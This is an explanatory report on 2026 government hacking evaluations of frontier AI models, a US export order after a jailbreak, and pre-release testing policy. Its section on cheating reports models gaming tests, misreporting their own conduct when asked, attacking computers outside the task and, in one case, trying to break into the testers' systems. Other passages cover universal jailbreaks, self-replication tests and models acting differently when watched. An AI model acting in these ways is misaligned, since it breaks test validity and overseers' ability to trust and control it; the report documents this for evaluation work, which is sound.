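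## The UK tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 for hacking ability

Two closed models made large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to only about 40 organisations, because it thought the model was too dangerous for general release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April for anyone to use. UK AISI published the results of its hacking tests on each model within about a week of its launch, and over the next three months it examined how far such results can be trusted.

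### Puzzles and simulated networks

UK AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to build harder tests as the models improved. It first asked models questions in a chat, then used capture-the-flag puzzles that each test a single skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

By spring 2026 the set had 95 puzzles, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the harder ones. UK AISI sorts the puzzles into four levels by the experience a human would need. The joint tests of 2024 already used the lower two, technical non-expert and apprentice. Practitioner puzzles require three to ten years of professional experience, and expert puzzles require more than ten.

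A model usually gets five attempts at each puzzle, and its score is the average success rate, so two successes in five attempts earn 40% for that puzzle. This is stricter than the 2024 hacking tests, in which one success in ten attempts earned full credit.

Even an expert puzzle tests a skill in isolation, but an attack on a real company chains together dozens of steps across many computers. UK AISI built its cyber ranges to measure how well models can do this. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and the institutes later used it to test Kimi K3. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model starts inside the network without any passwords. It is told whether it has finished but gets no hints about whether it is on the right track.

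A range gives two scores, the average number of steps completed and the share of attempts that reach the end. The average is good for tracking progress because it rises gradually as models improve. The share of completed attempts is closer to what a victim would care about.

### The results of April and May 2026

Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level puzzle. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 was the second. The table combines the figures that UK AISI published over about six weeks.

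| Model | Expert puzzles solved | Average steps on The Last Ones | Full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | Not given | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 68.6% | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | About 22 of 32 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | Not given | 6 of 10 |

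The table gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview, the figure UK AISI used when it compared the model with GPT-5.5 at the end of April. It is unclear why the figure changed from 73%, but the change is larger than GPT-5.5's lead. All four percentages in that column fit a total of 105 attempts, for example 21 puzzles with five attempts each. If that is right, GPT-5.5 had three more successful attempts than Mythos Preview. The two models were effectively level on the puzzles, and both were far ahead of GPT-5.4, which was only a month or so older.

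Neither model finished Cooling Tower at first. Both got stuck in the ordinary office systems that an attacker has to cross before reaching the industrial equipment, so the result shows little about their ability to attack that equipment.

In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The same post gives three full runs of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5 instead of two. With ten attempts each, two models that each had about a one in two chance of finishing would differ by three or more full runs about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which no other model had finished, is better evidence that it was stronger.

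*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, identifies the newer, stronger checkpoint as the one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. If that is right, UK AISI's first published result was for a weaker model than the one already in use. The institutes had a similar problem with o1 in 2024.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

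In December 2025, four months before Mythos Preview, UK AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of two years of testing. The report covered more than 30 models but did not name them or their developers in the results, so readers could follow the general trend but could not use it to check a particular company's claims.

Its hacking results already showed fast progress. The best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level puzzles in late 2023 and about half two years later. In 2025 UK AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level puzzle. Cyber ranges were still difficult. The report gives results for only the first three of nine stages in one range, and success was rare on the second and third. By April, a model could sometimes complete an entire 32-step attack on a different range.

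The report also covers fields in which UK AISI publishes much less about individual models. In 2024, the best models overtook PhD-level specialists on open-ended biology questions. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory when they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. Models' success rate on simplified tests of copying themselves to other computers rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but this was getting harder. One system took ten minutes to break, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

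### Task length and its doubling time

Percentages on a fixed set of puzzles stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. The December report therefore also expressed hacking ability as a length of time, a method that METR, the private evaluator, had developed for software work. The resulting number is called a time horizon. UK AISI now calculates it as follows:

1. It gives each puzzle a human completion time. Experts timed themselves on just over a third of the puzzles and estimated the rest.
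2. It runs a model on all the puzzles, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and they serve as a measure of computing cost.
3. It fits a curve to the success rates, which tend to fall as the puzzles get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%.
4. It plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve, which gives a doubling time.

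For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the horizon was 16 minutes. In other words, the model should succeed four times out of five on a puzzle that takes an expert 16 minutes, as long as it resembles the puzzles in the set. If a horizon of h₀ doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

A starting value of 16 minutes would grow to about 29 minutes in seven months if it doubled every eight months (16 × 2^(7/8)), or to about 45 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

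In November 2025, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, the figure in the December report. It reduced the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trend lines. With the same cap on tokens, UK AISI later put the frontier at roughly two hours. The increase from 16 minutes to two hours is partly due to starting from Sonnet 4.5, which was never a leading hacking model.

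The February estimate does not depend on any one model, because leaving out each in turn gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar figure, 4.2 months. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. Only six puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. The set had no harder puzzles, so UK AISI could not tell how quickly the models' success would drop on longer tasks, or whether April marked the start of a faster trend.

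### Caps on computing

The cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable with those of older models, but it makes newer models look weaker than they are. In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular each gave several models far larger budgets than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's puzzles only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took twice as many tokens as the one before.

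The reason appears to be that longer tasks take more text. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a human would need. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work would take billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those matter most for judging danger. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

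Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the time horizon of the leading models from about two hours to about 14. Progress also looked faster at the higher cap, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found the same effect in mathematics, software engineering and difficult academic questions. They argue that testers should publish a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. The lower end of the curve indicates what a criminal with little money could do, and the upper end what a government or a rich gang could do. On a set of medical conversations, however, every model stopped improving within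 the usual budget, probably because a model can run its code to see whether it works but has no such check on medical advice.

A government can afford larger token budgets. Attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average in March, so five attempts at each of 95 puzzles would cost less than $5,000 per model. Time may be a bigger problem for testers who have only a few days before a release.

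Besides giving a model more tokens, testers can improve the software around it. For the December report, UK AISI spent two weeks doing this for one model. The model's success rate on a set of practice puzzles rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it could reach a 25% success rate with about an eighth of the tokens it had needed before. UK AISI uses a simple agent to measure its published horizons, which also keeps them low.

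### Cheating

Some errors instead raise scores. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes cheated on its hacking tests. UK AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the task rules out or was never meant to allow. Models searched the internet for solutions, probed the testing software for the answer, or attacked computers that were not part of the puzzle. Solving a puzzle this way is weak evidence that a model has the skill the puzzle was meant to measure.

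UK AISI counted such attempts by having another AI model read the full record of each run, including the tested model's written reasoning. The testers refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and compared its verdicts with cases that people had found by hand. The Decoder reports that the share of runs with an attempt to cheat was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.4 figure is 67 of 475 runs, which matches five runs at each of the 95 puzzles. UK AISI treats these rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, and UK AISI thinks the details of a developer's training matter more.

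Cheating attempts at a rate of 8% or 11% could not change the score for the whole set by much, even if every attempt had worked. But if the attempts were concentrated on the hardest puzzles, which a model is least likely to solve honestly, they could account for a large part of an expert-level score. UK AISI therefore reads the records by hand before publishing a result. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

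Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models often failed to admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead anyway.

In the most serious case, UK AISI had set up a puzzle incorrectly, which made it unsolvable. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. No information leaked, and UK AISI tightened its security afterwards. However, in a later test that same month, AI agents took action against real people and organisations.

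A model could also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. For the December report, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that reasoned about underperforming. It found none, but the search would miss a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasoning. In a few records, the model noticed that it was being tested and behaved differently, which would make a low score from it harder to trust.

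### No defenders

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation, because neither range had defenders or a penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI's later conclusion about Kimi K3 was limited in the same way.

The finding is still serious because many organisations are poorly defended. British businesses received an open letter about the risk. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that AI would increasingly expose organisations that had neglected their security, The Record reported. He added that defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

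UK AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and defences, because undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. The caveat about weak defences was fair for the spring models, but it no longer applied to the newest ones by December, when they got into UK AISI's hardened network.

### What the companies claimed

Anthropic's own results for Mythos Preview were consistent with UK AISI's. According to its system card, the model solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, on each of ten attempts. In the joint tests of late 2024, o1 had solved 45% of the full set of 40 with ten tries at each. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer very informative and put more weight on tests with real software. On one of these, in which a model must reproduce known flaws in open-source programs, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus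 4.6 67%.

The card also summarises results from unnamed outside testers, who had an early version of the model. It was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, but it failed on an industrial one. The tests are almost certainly UK AISI's, though the card says the company network attack would take an expert "over 10 hours" and UK AISI estimates 20. In a harder test of whether the model could break out of a sealed environment, it found no new flaws in one that was up to date and properly set up. UK AISI's post does not mention this failure.

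Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. After UK AISI published its results for GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. But that comparison used the weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and placed the stronger version seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a likely range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The difference suggests a lead of around four months, which is shorter than Anthropic's estimate but much longer than the 16 days between the launches. Epoch AI's index includes UK AISI's puzzles and cyber ranges, so it is not a fully independent check on the institute's results.

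Epoch AI found less support for Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new flaws, not just at exploiting known ones. By May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations had more than tripled from their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

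The curl result also bears on what UK AISI's spending curves mean for defenders. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who concluded that a system's owners must spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers spend exploiting them to protect it. This would follow if spending more always uncovered more flaws. There is always something left to find in a range whose designers have planted a route to the end, but well-checked software may run out of flaws that a given model can detect.

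OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest so far. They mattered more than Anthropic's because the public could use GPT-5.5. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given it, including those in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration fault.

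## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 led OpenAI to update the model's safeguards, but the public could still use it. In June, another reported jailbreak led the US Commerce Department to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all users worldwide. The order lasted 18 days and was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

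### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that blocked requests for help with hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Fable 5's model card as reporting that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours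 and extended it to longer agent work within days. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak worked only on a limited range of requests.

Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. The White House learned of it within days. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, later declined to confirm or deny this, according to S&P Global (2026).

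The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the company as saying that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to senior officials that day and argued that the bypass was narrow.

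At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to let any foreign national, anywhere, use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Commerce's order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The export rules count anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, so the order covered students and workers on visas in the United States as well as users abroad. An internet address shows only a user's approximate location. The order took effect at once, and by the company's account hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Anthropic switched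 both models off for all users that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem.

### The disputed evidence

The government did not publish the letter or its evidence. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what the models would do for such users. Anthropic said officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

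The administration's case therefore has to be pieced together from remarks by officials and their allies. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model. Sacks went further and wrote of the "operability of a cyber weapon". If that was right, the alarm is understandable, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. But Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he presented his account as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside the government.

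Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute ended, gives a much milder account. It says the Amazon researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

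Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). She is an outside expert, but she got the report from Anthropic, which had an interest in finding readers who would agree with the company.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the specific answers in the report were unremarkable, but weaker evidence about the technique. A method that gets a very capable model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones that no other public model could find, and a test on easy flaws would not reveal this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, while the administration's supporters say it exposed all of them. Testing the technique on difficult software and comparing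 the results with those of other models could settle the question, but neither side has published such a test.

Anthropic's description of the incident as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also a little generous by the company's own rules. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should and should not block. Finding flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk, and the classifiers block many such requests only as a margin of safety. But exploit development counts as high-risk, and the company wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It therefore seems that the safeguards should have stopped the one piece of demonstration code, even if a weaker model could have written it.

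Many observers suspected another motive for the order. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI policy, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and noted that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China. Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

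### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's office, can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Commerce has fairly regularly sent these letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment that sell to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. BIS does not have to ask for public comment first. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order either, and that the law did not require them to.

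Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepted that the models' reported abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but called a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world unprecedented. The second provision is an odd basis for cutting off civilian users in other countries, such as a hospital in Canada.

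Lawyers also doubted that using a model is an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer back, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

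To apply the order to foreign nationals inside the United States, the government must rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model does not release the technology behind it. According to the essay, the government would probably reply that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of another model's answers (distillation), so the answers do reveal some of the technology. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it, and the essay argues that there is no reason to treat a chatbot more strictly.

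Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build an attack tool might qualify. He called the legal framework plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's earlier designation. On this theory, Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to filter out the dangerous answers, which is why Amazon's report matters to the legal argument.

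The order's secrecy drew as much criticism as its legal theory. Just Security's contributors wrote that private, one-off directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat, and asked Commerce to say what Anthropic had to do and whether other models could be treated the same way. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead list the technical features that worried it in a public control category for new technologies, so that every developer would know which features were restricted.

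On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, published in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), and requested answers by 26 June. They asked which technical evaluations the order was based on, who had carried them out, whether other public models could do the same things, and what would make the department lift the restriction. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which probably spared the government from defending its theory in court.

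### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use it, while Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The government could approve known organisations one by one, but it could not do this with members of the public who used Fable 5.

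For Fable 5, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It did not publish the number of attempts. Supporting such a figure with 95% confidence would take only about 300 attempts, all blocked (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the figure covers one known technique, and an attacker would try variations on it.

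The repair may also have made little practical difference. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration in Anthropic's comparison. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse, a user who repeats the Amazon researchers' requests could get much the same help as before. The new classifier also wrongly blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic had already made Fable 5's classifiers more cautious than those of any earlier model.

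On 30 June Commerce conditionally lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

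### CAISI's part

CAISI tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones during the talks, as Jacobs also reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's conclusions. It wrote of the safeguards that the centre's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI appears to have published nothing about the tests. The 99% figure also comes from Anthropic, which did not say whether CAISI had measured it independently. In his public statement on 30 June, Lutnick said only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

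"Extraordinarily strong" is also a judgement without a scale. UK AISI's published work on other models included the hours its testers needed to find a jailbreak, so readers can compare systems. Nothing similar is public for CAISI's work on Fable 5. Anthropic had a commercial reason to quote the most flattering sentence available, although misquoting the department that had just shut down its product would have been risky.

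If Anthropic quoted CAISI fairly, government testers praised the same safeguards that the government had treated as broken on 12 June. In July, Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled this work and named CAISI, but he did not say when CAISI had done it. CAISI may have examined Amazon's technique before the order went out, in which case it seems to have found both a serious gap and very good safeguards, which is possible because a strong system can still have one serious gap. Or it may have examined the technique only afterwards, in which case Commerce withdrew a product because of a private company's report that its own testers had not yet checked.

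American and British testers had examined Fable 5, but neither country's testing body clears models for release. CEPA, a policy institute, therefore went too far when it complained in a commentary that the government had "reviewed and cleared" the model before launch and then disabled it. A company that cooperates with testers receives their findings, but its cooperation does not protect it from a later order.

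### What Anthropic promised

In the post announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

1. Designated government partners will get expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work beside the evaluators.
2. Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
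3. It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The offer of computing power could help CAISI a lot, given its small budget, but it also makes CAISI more dependent on Anthropic. Like the published terms of 2024, the promise of early access sets no minimum number of days, and Anthropic presumably decides which models advance the frontier enough to qualify. The commitments cover only American agencies, so they did not apply to UK AISI, which Anthropic reportedly left out of testing Mythos 5.1 two months later.

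Anthropic objected to the procedure, not to government power over releases as such. A few days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. In its post of 30 June, the company asked for binding regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

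### A scale for jailbreaks

Much of the argument in June was about how serious one jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. CNAS's own proposal, published on 26 June, also uses four criteria, three of which nearly match the assessors' criteria.

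| What assessors ask | Anthropic's name | CNAS's name |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are the abilities it unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can other people get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort turns it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | – |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | – | Depth |

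Capability gain counts most on Anthropic's scale. Assessors measure it against the tools attackers already have, and if the gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the summed score understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

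Anthropic's account of the evidence, in which weaker models could do everything in the report, would probably make Amazon's technique a CJS-0, while the account given by the administration's supporters would put it near the top of the scale. A shared scale would have made clear to both sides what they disagreed about, but the score still depends on who compares the jailbroken model with its rivals and how thoroughly they test it. CNAS wanted CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process that would reproduce each reported attack, try variants, test it on other companies' models, and match the response to the severity. Anthropic's draft leaves more of the work with developers. The company promised to start countermeasures immediately for the worst class of jailbreak, monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and let outside researchers submit jailbreaks through the bug-reporting platform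 HackerOne.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick let some partners back onto Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had shown officials what the models could do before launch, and it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" before a wider release in the following weeks.

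Nobody had reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6. The government was concerned about the models' ability and responded by limiting who could use them, a decision that developers had made alone in the earlier voluntary tests. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI complied with the request but said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

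Restrictions of this kind do little about foreign models. Kimi K2.7 had reproduced everything in Amazon's report, and an order to an American company does not apply to it. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards in the American market.

The request to OpenAI came two weeks after the order to Anthropic, so OpenAI knew what a refusal might lead to. Kessler was open about this in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. The executive order of 2 June had only invited developers to share their models before release, but Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not.

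## Executive Order 14409 and the classified hacking benchmark

The "tools" that Kessler mentioned backed up a milder procedure. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department moved against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release and puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models are strong enough to be covered. Developers may decline, because an executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself force a company to do anything.

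The administration had considered something stricter. In early May, the press reported that officials were considering mandatory reviews before release and that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. American intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to try Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and the model identified weaknesses within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", which he attributed to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. But the official who spoke to the Associated Press pointed out that finding a weakness within hours does not mean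 exploiting it within hours.

### What section 3 contains

Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with defending computer networks, and only section 3 covers the testing programme. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks, 60 days to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for hacking ability, choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers willing to share such models.

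The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording does not make clear whether this means setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, read it to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the director then applies it. The Federation of American Scientists reads it to mean that the director does both. On either reading, the NSA has a role in both tasks, and nobody outside the government is guaranteed a role in either.

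Covered models are those the government asks to see early. Section 2 also directs the Homeland Security secretary to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The ability to find security flaws makes these models dangerous when attackers use them, but also useful to a hospital checking its own systems.

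Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a covered model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before public release, which comes much later in a staged launch. For Mythos Preview, the government's access period would have come before the first 40 or so organisations got the model.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers three days still meets the terms. By UK AISI's timings, three days would allow little more than automated tests. The full 30 days would allow those tests and a week or two of closer manual testing, but probably not an uplift study too.

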